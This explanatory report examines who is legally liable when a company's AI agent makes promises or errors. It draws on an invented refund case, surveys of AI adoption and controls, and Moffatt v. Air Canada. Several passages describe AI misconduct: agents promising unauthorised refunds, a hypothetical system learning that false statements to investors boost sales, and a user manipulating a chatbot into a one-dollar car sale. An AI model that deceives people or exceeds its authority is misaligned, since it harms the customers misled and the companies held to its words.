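# Who answers when a company's AI makes a promise or a mistake

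## When a company answers for what its AI does

Companies have long had to answer for much of what their employees, go-betweens and machines do in their name. Many now also give work to AI agents, which are systems that take actions, such as issuing a refund or placing an order, without a person approving each one. Surveys of employers find that many more plan to do so. Sooner or later, such a system promises something the company never meant to offer or makes a mistake, and someone wants to know who has to put it right. Few American statutes or court decisions mention AI agents by name, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes, so the answer depends mostly on older law on contracts, agency, negligence and discrimination.

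Most of that law applies to the following invented case. A customer buys a $400 espresso machine from an online retailer that allows refunds for thirty days. On day forty-one she opens the help chat on the retailer's site, and the AI agent tells her she will get her $400 back if she returns the machine. She pays $30 for postage and buys a different machine elsewhere. Nobody at the retailer reads the chat, and a week later an employee in the returns department notices the date and refuses the refund.

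The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, whoever built it. It licensed the agent from a supplier, which built the agent on a third company's language model. The customer could in principle turn to the retailer, the manager who set up the agent, the supplier, the maker of the model, or the retailer's insurer. The Law Commission (2025), which reviews the law of England and Wales, adds other candidates, including the firms that collect and prepare the data.

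Her chances against these people differ a great deal. The manager is an unlikely target. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that when a go-between has authority and the outsider knows whom they represent, the contract is between the outsider and the company. The manager also never spoke to her. The supplier has a contract with the retailer but none with the customer. That contract may decide which of the two companies ultimately bears the loss, but the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out that it does not bind consumers, so the retailer cannot use it to reject her claim. The model's maker is even further removed from her. The insurer ordinarily owes money to the retailer, and only for what the policy covers.

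### Promises, mistakes and who has to pay

The customer received a commitment in the chat, which is a statement or act that may bind a company, such as a price, a refund promise or an accepted order. An error need not commit anyone to anything. If the agent had told her that the machine runs on 110 volts when it needs 220, that would have been only a mistake of fact. Some statements are both errors and commitments. For example, "Our policy allows refunds for sixty days" misstates the policy, but a lawyer could also present it as an offer to give her sixty days to get a refund.

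How much a person can recover depends on whether the AI's words are treated as a promise or a false statement. A person who enforces a promise gets what the other side promised, here $400. A person who sues over a false statement ordinarily recovers what she lost by believing it, which might be the postage, something for a second machine she would not otherwise have bought, and the old machine back. An AI agent can also make many errors that are not statements, such as canceling the wrong order or turning down a qualified job applicant. These errors are also part of a company's exposure, meaning the losses, claims and penalties it could face because of what its AI does.

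Accountability means having to explain, correct or pay for an outcome, and legal liability is the part of it that a court can enforce. The manager may have to explain to a director why nobody tried the agent on a late return, and may lose a bonus over it, without owing the customer anything. Firms also sometimes pay without a court order. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who honoured the wrong prices that the company's AI tools had quoted to customers. Sometimes nobody is liable, and the loss stays with whoever suffered it. The Law Commission points out that this already happens with harm caused by people and companies, and that lawmakers have to decide whether a particular gap in liability is acceptable.

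### Why nobody can sue the software

The law firm Burges Salmon describes legal personality as the ability to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. A company has it, separately from the people who run it. So do a river in New Zealand and temples in India. AI systems do not have it, so the customer cannot bring a claim against the agent. A judgment against the agent would also be worth nothing to her, because it owns nothing.

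Punishing the AI agent would also achieve little. The law disciplines human agents partly by putting their pay, reimbursement and jobs at risk. Desai and Riedl argue that this doesn't work on software, which isn't aware of a penalty in the way a person is. Lawmakers could grant AI systems legal personality, a possibility the Law Commission has raised. But unless someone also provided the new legal person with money or insurance, the main beneficiaries would be deployers, who could leave it liable for their worst promises.

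American lawyers usually start from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a much-cited summary of the case law on people who act for others. Under its rules, a computer program is an "instrumentality" of the person who uses it, and its malfunctions have the same legal consequences as any other tool's, even if neither its designer nor its user foresaw them. *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?* (Helms, Krieser and Wolf, 2024) retells the rule's illustration. A man trains his dog to fetch beer from a shopkeeper, who bills the owner. The dog then starts making trips that nobody ordered. The owner has to pay for that beer too, because the shopkeeper had no notice that anything had changed.

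The espresso machine example is a close match, except that the retailer may have printed its thirty-day rule on the receipt. If it did, the customer arguably had notice, and the retailer will emphasize that. She can reply that people ask a help desk to find out whether a rule applies to them.

### The routes from the agent's act to the retailer

The word "agent" causes confusion. Computer scientists use it for software that acts towards a goal. Lawyers use it for a person who has agreed to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control. Software cannot agree to anything in that sense, so an AI agent is not a legal agent. Lawyers still borrow the tests of agency law because they need a way to handle attribution, which means treating a machine's act as the act of a particular person or company.

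Actual authority is power that the principal really gave, either explicitly or by implication. Desai and Riedl illustrate implied authority with an employer who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get a document to a city 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant picks a $150 courier over rivals that charge $100 and $75. Nobody mentioned price, but the choice is probably within the assistant's authority because a reasonable person in that position could believe the employer would accept it.

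Software has no reasonable belief to examine, or none that a court knows how to examine. According to Baker McKenzie, the practical substitute is to look at the permissions, credentials, instructions and system access that the company gave the agent. If the manager wrote the thirty-day rule into the agent's instructions, the agent had no actual authority to promise the refund. But if the manager allowed it to approve refunds of up to $500 and left the thirty-day rule in a staff handbook that the system was never given, the customer has a fair argument that the agent had that authority.

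She will probably do better with apparent authority, since she can't see the instructions. Apparent authority is the power to bind a company that arises when the company's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe the power exists. According to *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on AI customer service, the scripts and protocols inside a chatbot settle its actual authority, while its apparent authority depends on what the business led customers to think it could do. On Helms and colleagues' view, a link on the retailer's site inviting people to bring their order problems to the assistant might be enough. According to the firm Thomson Geer, a company's internal limits are irrelevant under Australian law unless the company has communicated them to the outsider.

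The reason for siding with outsiders is practical. Desai and Riedl argue that if companies could keep the good bargains their agents made and disown the bad ones, nobody could rely on an agent, and companies would lose the benefit of having agents.

The belief must be reasonable, so a customer could rely on a promise to refund $400 for a $400 machine, but not $4,000. Helms and colleagues think a customer who manipulates a chatbot into agreeing with everything, as one did to "buy" a car for a dollar, has almost no chance in court. They also advise companies to state expressly that the bot cannot bind them. Such a statement would help the retailer here, though Helms and colleagues concede that warnings about false answers can defeat the purpose of having a chatbot.

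The retailer can also create authority afterwards. A principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act may be bound by it, which lawyers call ratification. So if the retailer refuses to pay the $400 but keeps the espresso machine, it weakens its case.

Once authority establishes whose promise it was, contract law determines whether anyone can enforce it. A contract requires an offer, an acceptance and something given in exchange. The customer sent back the machine at her own expense because the agent told her to, and a court could well treat that as her side of the bargain. The retailer's refusal to pay would then be a breach of contract. An objection that no employee saw the exchange would be unlikely to succeed, since statutes on electronic contracts have long accepted that software can make agreements without a person looking. If the bargain fails for some technical reason,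 American courts can still enforce the promise under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, which applies when the maker should have expected someone to act on the promise, someone did, and injustice would follow if it were not enforced.

A company can be liable for negligent misrepresentation even without a contract, if it makes a false statement without reasonable care and someone reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss. A Canadian tribunal found Air Canada liable on this basis in 2024. The fullest treatment for England is a July 2026 legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The statement does not cover how AI forms contracts, and it does not bind the courts, but judges are likely to read it. According to Slaughter and May's summary, the panel thinks that if a business presents its website chatbot as authorised to speak for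 it, a court would probably attribute the chatbot's statements to the business. Someone who only passes on output as AI-generated, without knowing whether it is true, is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

Finally, to judge whether the company was careless, the panel would look much more at the decisions people made when designing, testing and deploying the system than at the sentence it produced. In the refund case, one question would be whether the retailer ever tested the agent on a purchase more than thirty days old.

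In England, at least, vicarious liability does not cover what an AI system does on its own. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for a wrong done by another, typically an employer for an employee, even when the employer did nothing wrong. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains, in its account of the panel's reasoning, that another legal person must have committed the wrong, and an AI system is not a legal person. If a clerk had asked an AI system for a draft and carelessly sent it, the retailer would be liable for the clerk's carelessness. Without a clerk, the customer has to show that the retailer itself broke a promise or failed to take care.

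The panel does recognise some duties that cannot be delegated, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. A hospital is likely to be liable for harm from an AI system even if it was not negligent in allowing the system's use. Paying an ordinary refund is not that kind of duty. Baker McKenzie cites vicarious liability as another reason to expect claims against the company under American law, but does not discuss the absence of a human wrongdoer.

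A company can be liable for discrimination even if its AI made no promise and said nothing false. Suppose the AI agent often bent the thirty-day rule, but less often for customers with foreign names. Each refusal would follow the written policy, and the unfairness would appear only when someone compared many decisions. In the best-known American dispute, which is about hiring, a court allowed job applicants to proceed with claims against the software company Workday on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers who used its screening tools. That theory allows claims against the supplier, which our refund customer would find very hard to bring.

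### When no one reads it first

According to a maxim attributed to a 1970s IBM presentation, a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision (RedMonk, 2024). Computers still cannot be held accountable in law, but companies have begun to let them make management decisions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes this change as a move from "copilots", which produce content on request, to "autopilots", which plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement.

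The difference is who checks the output before it has any effect. The Law Commission contrasts a diagnostic system, where a doctor may review every result before the patient hears it, with a customer-service chatbot that runs with hardly any oversight unless someone escalates a complaint to a person. An alert doctor can stop a bad result, but the first person to read the chatbot's answer is the customer, who has no reason to question it if it is good news.

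A fault can then repeat for a long time. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 5,000 refund chats a week and makes the same mistake in one of every fifty. That is 100 promises, or $40,000 a week, spread over parcels that reach different employees on different days. A colleague would have noticed a confused clerk after a few such promises. The technology outlet Digital Today relays an account of a similar case from Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice-president, in which a customer-service agent approved refunds against company policy. It also describes a drinks maker whose system did not recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, leaving the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus units. These short, second-hand anecdotes don't show how common such failures are. Kolt adds that a failure in one agent may spread to others that depend on it.

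Some wrongs can also be harder to prove when fewer people are involved. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors by itself and learns that false statements increase sales. Making such statements knowingly or recklessly is a crime in English law. But because no employee read the letters, it may be hard to prove that the company knew they were false, or even that it was aware of the risk and unreasonably took it. Companies are less likely to avoid liability in civil claims. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce as finding it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

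That exception is probably narrower than it sounds. In negligence, even a very small risk can count as foreseeable, and the claimant does not have to show that anyone could have predicted exactly how the harm would happen. A retailer that knows chatbots sometimes invent policies would struggle to argue that this one was unforeseeable. It could still defeat a negligence claim by showing that it took every reasonable precaution, but that defence would not ordinarily help against a contract claim.

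The last difficulty is finding out why the agent did it. An employee can give reasons and be questioned about them, but even the designers of an AI system may be unable to say what produced a given output, and the Law Commission warns that the system's own explanation is not necessarily reliable. This may matter less in the espresso machine example, because a customer who sues on the promise needs the chat transcript and her postage receipt and does not have to show why the agent made the promise. The reason becomes important when the retailer has paid her and a hundred others and wants to recover the money from the supplier. If that claim depends on a defect, the retailer has to show what went wrong inside a system it did not build, probably with expensive expert evidence, and the supplier may claim that the technical details are a trade secret.

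## What employers plan to deploy and what controls they report

It is hard to say how many companies, like the retailer, have an AI agent that can commit them to something before any employee checks it. Large surveys mostly measure something broader, such as whether a business uses AI or expects to, and cover policies and oversight separately. Their results also differ widely, with American surveys putting AI use in late 2025 at 18%, 41% or 78%, depending on who was surveyed and what was counted.

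### What employers expect to do

Employers give the highest numbers when asked about the future. In the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*, 86% of employers expected AI and information processing to transform their business by 2030. The report surveyed more than 1,000 employers with over 14 million workers in total, an average of about 14,000 each. The newest edition, *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), appeared on December 3 and draws on more than 1,500 employers with over 24 million workers.

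These companies are mostly very large, and "transform" is vague. A newspaper losing readers to chatbots could expect AI to transform its business without deploying any AI itself.

*State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), by the consultancy Deloitte, surveyed 3,235 directors and senior executives in 24 countries in August and September 2025. It asked how much their organizations used AI agents, with answers ranging from "not at all" through minimal, moderate and extensive use to full integration. Of those surveyed, 23% reported at least moderate use, and 74% expected to reach that level within two years. Deloitte thinks agents will have their greatest effect in customer support, which is where our retailer put its own.

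The 74% of respondents were predicting how much their company would use agents, although Deloitte's summary describes them as companies that "plan to deploy" agents. A prediction doesn't mean that a company has approved a budget, and moderate use doesn't necessarily include core work. Only 3% of respondents said that their organisation used agents extensively or had fully integrated them, while 28% expected theirs to reach that level in two years.

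The sample behind the 74% also leans towards enthusiasts. Every organisation already had at least one AI system in daily use, and every respondent had some part in managing AI or making decisions about it.

Deloitte also sells help with this work. Its *Turn AI adoption into AI advantage*, a brochure promoting Google's platform for agents, repeats the expected rise from 23% to 74%. McKinsey, another consultancy with a well-known AI survey, advises companies on adopting AI, and the main survey of controls comes from Littler, a law firm that advises employers. Each firm gains when readers conclude that they are behind and need advice, though its numbers may still be sound. The statistical agencies and central banks that run similar surveys don't sell such services.

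Employers have a mixed record of predicting their own AI use. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares the share of American businesses that expected to use AI in six months with the share that did. In the third quarter of 2023, according to the news site TechInformed, businesses expected the share to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. Two years later, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

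The forecasts came within two percentage points on average, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. Two points is a large error when fewer than one in ten businesses use AI, as was the case for much of that period.

Predictions about what AI will do to a company have been less accurate. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's head count over the next year. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* shows that a year later 14% reported a reduction and 39% expected one in the following year. Deloitte's 74% figure deserves more caution than a six-month forecast of any AI use, because Deloitte asked people to look two years ahead at a technology that 77% of them were using minimally or not at all.

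### How many businesses use AI now

The best count of American businesses using AI comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has a sample of 1.2 million businesses and sends questions to about 200,000 of them every two weeks. It asks whether the business has used AI in the last two weeks "in any of its business functions". The share answering yes stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By the end of the year it had reached 25.0%, with 28.2% expecting to use AI within six months. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes these latest figures from a Goldman Sachs report, which also puts use 2.3 points above what businesses had predicted six months earlier.

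The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive rounds of the survey up to early October and found that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. Willison also noted that since October 19, following an executive order, the questionnaire has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explained that this used to be called AI. The 25.0% probably reflects the new wording. It is too early to say whether the change has confused anyone.

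Knowing that a business uses AI tells us little about what the AI does. For a few months from November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses more detailed questions, and about 117,000 responded. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that among businesses using AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. They were least likely to use it in distribution, production and sourcing. Most (57%) used it in three or fewer functions.

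Much of the AI use in sales and marketing is probably drafting text that an employee reads before anyone else does, so a mistake usually has to get past somebody before it commits the company. Bonney and colleagues found that writing and editing was by far the most common task for which workers used generative AI, at 85%. In *How small businesses are really using AI around the country*, Scribner (2026) reports that among 2,474 graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses, 64% used AI to write marketing content. Owners who have completed a business course are hardly typical, but the pattern is similar.

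In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries between May 4 and June 8, 2026.

Those shares are higher than McKinsey's results for individual functions because scaling agents in any one function is enough to count. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of all McKinsey's respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and only 3% in manufacturing. Since 36% of the respondents worked for the larger organisations, the overall share scaling agents in at least one function comes to about 28%, more than twice the share for any single function. The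 three leading functions mostly serve the company's own staff, so agents there are less likely to offer a customer a refund, though they can still do expensive damage.

### Why the figures disagree

In 2024 and 2025, researchers were already puzzling over the gap between official and commercial estimates of how many firms use AI. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites a comparison in which the Census Bureau's estimate was about 9% and McKinsey's was 72%. Consultants' commercial interests cannot entirely explain the gap, because central banks get high numbers too. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. Three of the four teams behind the survey came from central banks, according to American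 Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. The table shows those results alongside two others from about the same time.

| What the survey measured | Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI in any business function | December 2025 | 18% | Allen |
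| The same Census question, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Firms in four countries that use AI, according to their executives | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |

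Counting workers instead of firms raises the AI adoption rate because large firms use AI more and employ more people. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only about 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% and employ 56%. If nine shops have ten employees each, one chain has 910, and only the chain uses AI, the adoption rate is 10% by firm. By worker it is 91%, though most of the chain's employees may never use AI themselves.

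Allen thinks the gaps are probably mainly due to differences in whom the surveys sample and what they count. Weighting alone explains only part of the gap. When the Census researchers weighted their own data by employment, the result rose from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the 78% from the executives' survey. Something else must explain much of the gap, and Allen suggests several possibilities.

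Survey results depend partly on who fills in the form. An executive may know about AI projects that the employee answering the Census Bureau does not, and 10 to 11% of Census respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI. Executives may also feel some pressure to say that it does, because investors and directors now expect it. Their answers in the four-country survey suggest that a firm can report using AI even when its use and effects are limited. They used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

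Only about one business in ten responded while the Census Bureau was asking its detailed questions, so non-response could also have skewed the published share. If businesses that use AI were more or less willing than others to respond, the share would be wrong, and nobody can tell from the responses alone by how much.

The wording of survey questions affects how much AI use companies report. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". Allen notes that when it broadened the question to any business function, the reported rate rose by 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing and 10.6 points (47%) in professional services. The increase in manufacturing probably came mostly from factories reporting AI they already used.

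The narrower wording captures a distinction economists care about. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, contrasts a business whose workers need AI to make what customers pay for with one that has only automated its customer service. The first is more interesting for a study of productivity, but the second may well matter more for the question of who answers for a promise, because customer service is where outsiders hear what the company will do for them. A business can keep AI out of everything it regards as core and still have a chatbot offering refunds.

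A survey's headline figure can also change a lot depending on the cut-off the survey firm chooses. In Deloitte's January 2026 report, 84% of companies had not redesigned jobs around AI. In a later edition, Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, 60% had redesigned jobs to at least a moderate degree, but only 15% had done so extensively or completely. It seems more likely that the first edition counted only the larger changes than that so many companies reorganised within months. If so, the real share hardly changed, from 16% to 15%.

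### The controls employers report

The most detailed figures on controls come from Littler's annual survey of American employers (Littler, 2026), which 303 people completed online in March 2026. Littler asked them, "Which of the following AI governance measures has your organization implemented?", and they could select all that applied.

| Measure | Share of employers |
|---|---|
| Formal policy on AI use in the workplace | 68% |
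| Formal review or approval of AI tools or uses | 55% |
| Restrictions on what information staff may enter | 54% |
| Committee responsible for AI oversight | 45% |
| Checks on outside AI suppliers | 45% |
| Training on particular approved tools | 43% |
| Limits on AI for certain functions or decisions | 41% |
| Training on legal, compliance or ethical risks | about 25% |
| None | 13% |

Larger employers reported more. Of these, 79% had a formal policy, 70% had a review process and 54% had an oversight committee.

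Littler calls the 68% a substantial increase from 2025, when 38% had a specific policy on employees' AI use. But another 13% had guidelines in 2025. If those employers now count their guidelines as a formal policy, the rise is from 51% to 68%, which is still quick for one year. The sample is also small enough that chance alone could shift any of these percentages by five or six points, even if Littler had picked its respondents at random.

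The respondents were unusual in other ways. Lawyers made up 62% of them, and 41% of the companies had more than 10,000 employees. Only 6% said their organisation did not use AI for anything (HR Dive, 2026), whereas in the Census data only about four in ten businesses with at least 250 employees report using it. In-house lawyers are well placed to know whether a policy exists, since they often write it, but they are less likely to know what refund limit an engineer has set for an AI customer-service agent.

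Most of the measures on the list would also have done little in the espresso machine case. A workplace AI policy typically tells employees what they may do with AI tools, and a rule about entering confidential information protects the company's data. The retailer could have had both and still promised the refund. A review before launch might have caught the problem if someone had thought to ask about late returns. The most relevant measure is a limit on using AI for certain functions or decisions, which 41% of employers reported. But a company could report such a limit because it bars AI from choosing whom to dismiss, even if it doesn't restrict what its chatbot can say.

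Littler's survey also doesn't show how strict each control is. It counts "formal review" the same way whether that means two weeks of testing by people trying to break the system or a form that a manager signs. Other evidence is needed to judge whether such controls work.

### Do controls lag behind deployment?

Many people have concluded that companies are deploying AI agents faster than they are building controls for them, usually from two numbers in Deloitte's January report. In that report, 74% of companies expect to make at least moderate use of agents, while 21% report "a mature model for governance of autonomous agents". Deloitte presents the two numbers together under the heading that agents are scaling faster than the guardrails.

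The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 74% is a forecast of agent use in late 2027, and those companies still have time to prepare. The 21% is the share with mature governance in autumn 2025. That autumn, a similar share of companies, 23%, were using agents at least moderately.

The totals do not show what proportion of companies with moderate or heavier use also had mature governance. It could be anything from zero to about nine in ten. Calculating it would require Deloitte to publish the governance answers separately for companies at each level of use.

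It is also unclear what respondents meant by "mature". Deloitte prints the survey question under most of its charts, but for this figure it gives neither the question nor a definition. It advises companies to define which decisions an agent may take alone, monitor its behaviour in real time and keep a record of everything it does, but respondents may have applied a very different standard. A bank with spending limits and a full log for every agent might hesitate to call its arrangements mature because its auditors keep finding gaps, while a smaller company with a monthly committee might be satisfied with its own.

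Littler's figures support a more modest version of the claim. If 94% of the employers it surveyed use AI somewhere and 68% have a formal policy, then at least 26% use AI without one. At least 7% use it with none of the listed measures, even if every employer that avoids AI also has no controls. The lag is greater for measures that take more work than writing a policy, such as training employees on the risks. Niloy Ray, who co-chairs Littler's AI practice, said employers are "still playing catch-up". That is a fair description of these figures, though a law firm would be expected to give it.

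The later edition of Deloitte's survey comes closest to covering the retailer's situation. Of the 3,500 senior leaders surveyed, 40% said their organisation let AI carry out decisions or actions without human approval to at least a moderate degree, and 23% said it remained unclear who was accountable for a bad outcome. Deloitte's summary does not specify whether the 23% is a share of all respondents or only of those whose organisations let AI act alone. Either way, a good number of large organisations have let AI act without deciding who must explain the result.

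A customer's claim would not ordinarily depend on settling this, but the confusion makes mistakes harder to find and correct, especially if nobody knows which systems are running. A company cannot set a refund limit on an agent it does not know about, and one AI leader whom Deloitte interviewed for the January report discovered that the company had no clear inventory of its active AI tools and models.

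### What companies say AI errors have cost them

In McKinsey's survey from the summer of 2025, 51% of respondents reported at least one negative consequence from AI, according to *McKinsey’s State Of AI*, an article on the trade site CX Today. The most common cause was inaccuracy, which 30% had experienced.

It is hard to estimate losses from these percentages. They count organisations that had any bad experience, so a misquoted figure in an internal memo could count the same as a month of wrong refunds. They do not show how many incidents occurred, how much money was involved, or whether the company, a customer or a supplier paid. A company with fifty AI systems also has far more chances to report an error than a company with one, even if each of its systems is more reliable.

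Some errors are never reported to the person answering the survey. If the retailer's agent grants late refunds and the returns department pays them without checking dates, the retailer loses money every week, but its executives, unaware of the loss, would report no problem. Respondents may also count an error as harm even though an employee caught it in time. The 51% could therefore understate or overstate the share of companies that lost something.

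In Littler's survey, 79% of respondents were concerned about AI-related lawsuits over the next twelve months, most often over data privacy (49%) and discrimination or bias (45%). Respondents also worried about keeping records and being able to explain decisions (35%). The retailer would face the same difficulty if it tried to recover its money from the supplier. However, anticipating lawsuits is part of a lawyer's job, and these answers do not show how many claims anyone has received, which insurers have a more direct interest in counting.

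Littler did not ask about losses, so its survey cannot show whether companies with better controls lose less. Deloitte says that companies whose senior leaders actively shape AI governance get "significantly greater business value" than those that leave it to technical teams, but it does not give the numbers behind that statement. Business value is also not the same as avoided losses, and well-run companies may be better at both governance and business.

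Even a survey covering both controls and losses could mislead. Companies that give agents the most to do are likely to have the most controls and also the most errors, because more conversations, orders and decisions can go wrong. Comparing these companies with others might then make it look as if controls cause losses. A fair test would count errors per thousand refunds or orders and follow the same companies before and after they introduced a control.

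## Air Canada's chatbot and its false promise to a customer

In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed a passenger, Jake Moffatt, about a refund. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Lawyers in several countries have since commented on the tribunal's nine-page ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

### What the chatbot told the passenger

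Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt visited the airline's site to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that someone who had to leave immediately, or had "already travelled", could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. But the words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page on Air Canada's site stating that the policy did not cover requests made after the travel was complete.

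Moffatt paid $794.98 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars) for a flight on November 12, and a few days later $845.38 for a flight home on November 18. An airline employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed applying for the fare retroactively.

Moffatt applied on November 17 and was still emailing the airline in February. An employee then conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada also offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt reported turning down. Moffatt had applied the day before the flight home, so the request for that ticket may have been in time even under the airline's own rule on the linked page, but the decision does not discuss this.

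### How the claim succeeded

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal theory. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated the complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. He took the test from a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada ruling about an employer that had misdescribed a job to an applicant. A claimant has to prove that the other side owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss.

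The duty matters because Moffatt had lost only money. Courts often refuse to compensate pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or property damage, unless the relationship between the two sides justified one in trusting the other's words. Rivers found in one sentence that an airline and its customer have such a relationship. There was also little doubt that the chatbot's answer was misleading, since it contradicted the linked page and the employee's email had conceded the point.

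Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The employee who argued the case for the airline may have had in mind a common clause in airlines' conditions of carriage, which says that no agent, servant or representative can change the terms. Such a clause might help against a claim that the chatbot had changed the contract, but it is a poor answer to a claim that the airline carelessly gave out false information.

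Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it, whether the information came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Rivers therefore didn't need to apply apparent authority or any other test from agency law.

The finding of carelessness is the weakest part of the decision. Rivers held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but had no evidence of how anyone had built, tested or checked it. Rivers reasoned that Air Canada had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. These are good reasons to find Moffatt's trust reasonable, but they don't show what the airline should have done differently. Rivers seems to have inferred carelessness from the contradiction between the chatbot and the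 page, and Air Canada offered nothing to rebut that inference.

Rivers accepted that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot's promise and would not have flown at the last minute at full price without it. Moffatt had asked about bereavement fares before booking and applied for the refund well within the 90 days, which was consistent with that account.

Rivers calculated the loss using a fare of $380 each way, because Air Canada was best placed to produce the real figure and had not done so. Rivers then added the taxes and fees Moffatt would have paid anyway. The award was $650.88, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02.

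The damages appear to be $20 too low. The two tickets cost $1,640.36 together, but the decision lists $1,630.36. The reduced outbound fare with its charges comes to $464.23, but the decision lists $474.23. Correcting both sums would raise the damages to $670.88.

Moffatt recovered about as much as if the chatbot had made a binding promise and the tribunal had enforced it, because Moffatt asked before buying. A truthful answer would have led to an application before the flight and a cheaper ticket. The customer with the espresso machine already owned it when the retailer's agent misinformed her, so a truthful answer would not have got her the $400. To recover that money, she would probably have to enforce the agent's words as a promise.

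### What a better-prepared airline could have argued

No court has to follow the decision. The tribunal's job is to resolve disputes quickly and informally. It decided this one on written evidence without a hearing, and it can accept evidence that a court would refuse. In an email to fellow legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, presents it in his blog post *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) as an incremental step from earlier law on people's liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

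Even that step may be smaller than it looks, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about what kind of system its chatbot was. *AI Gone Wild*, by the American law firm Manatt, claims in its subtitle that the chatbot "fabricated" the refund policy, as a language model might. But Moffatt used the chatbot nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee could just as well have written the answer, with its link and emphasised text, in advance and got it wrong or failed to update it.

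If an employee wrote the chatbot's answer, Rivers was plainly right that a chatbot and a fixed web page should be treated the same. But his decision is then a weaker guide to systems that compose a new answer for every customer, because no employee chooses their words and the same question may get a correct answer one day and a false one the next.

Air Canada had an employee argue its case, which is understandable because a lawyer could easily have cost more than the $880 Moffatt claimed. With more preparation, it could have contested the finding that it was careless, perhaps by showing how it tested the chatbot against its fare rules, how many bereavement questions the chatbot got right, and how soon staff corrected the errors they knew about. Moffatt could have replied that an airline with a fixed rule on late applications could have had the chatbot recite it. But the tribunal would then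 have had to decide what reasonable care requires.

The airline could also have argued more forcefully that Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was unreasonable. The chatbot's answer linked to the correct rule, and Moffatt spoke to an employee that same day and could have asked about it. I doubt this argument would often succeed against a consumer, because the chatbot's answer was clear and left no obvious question to ask.

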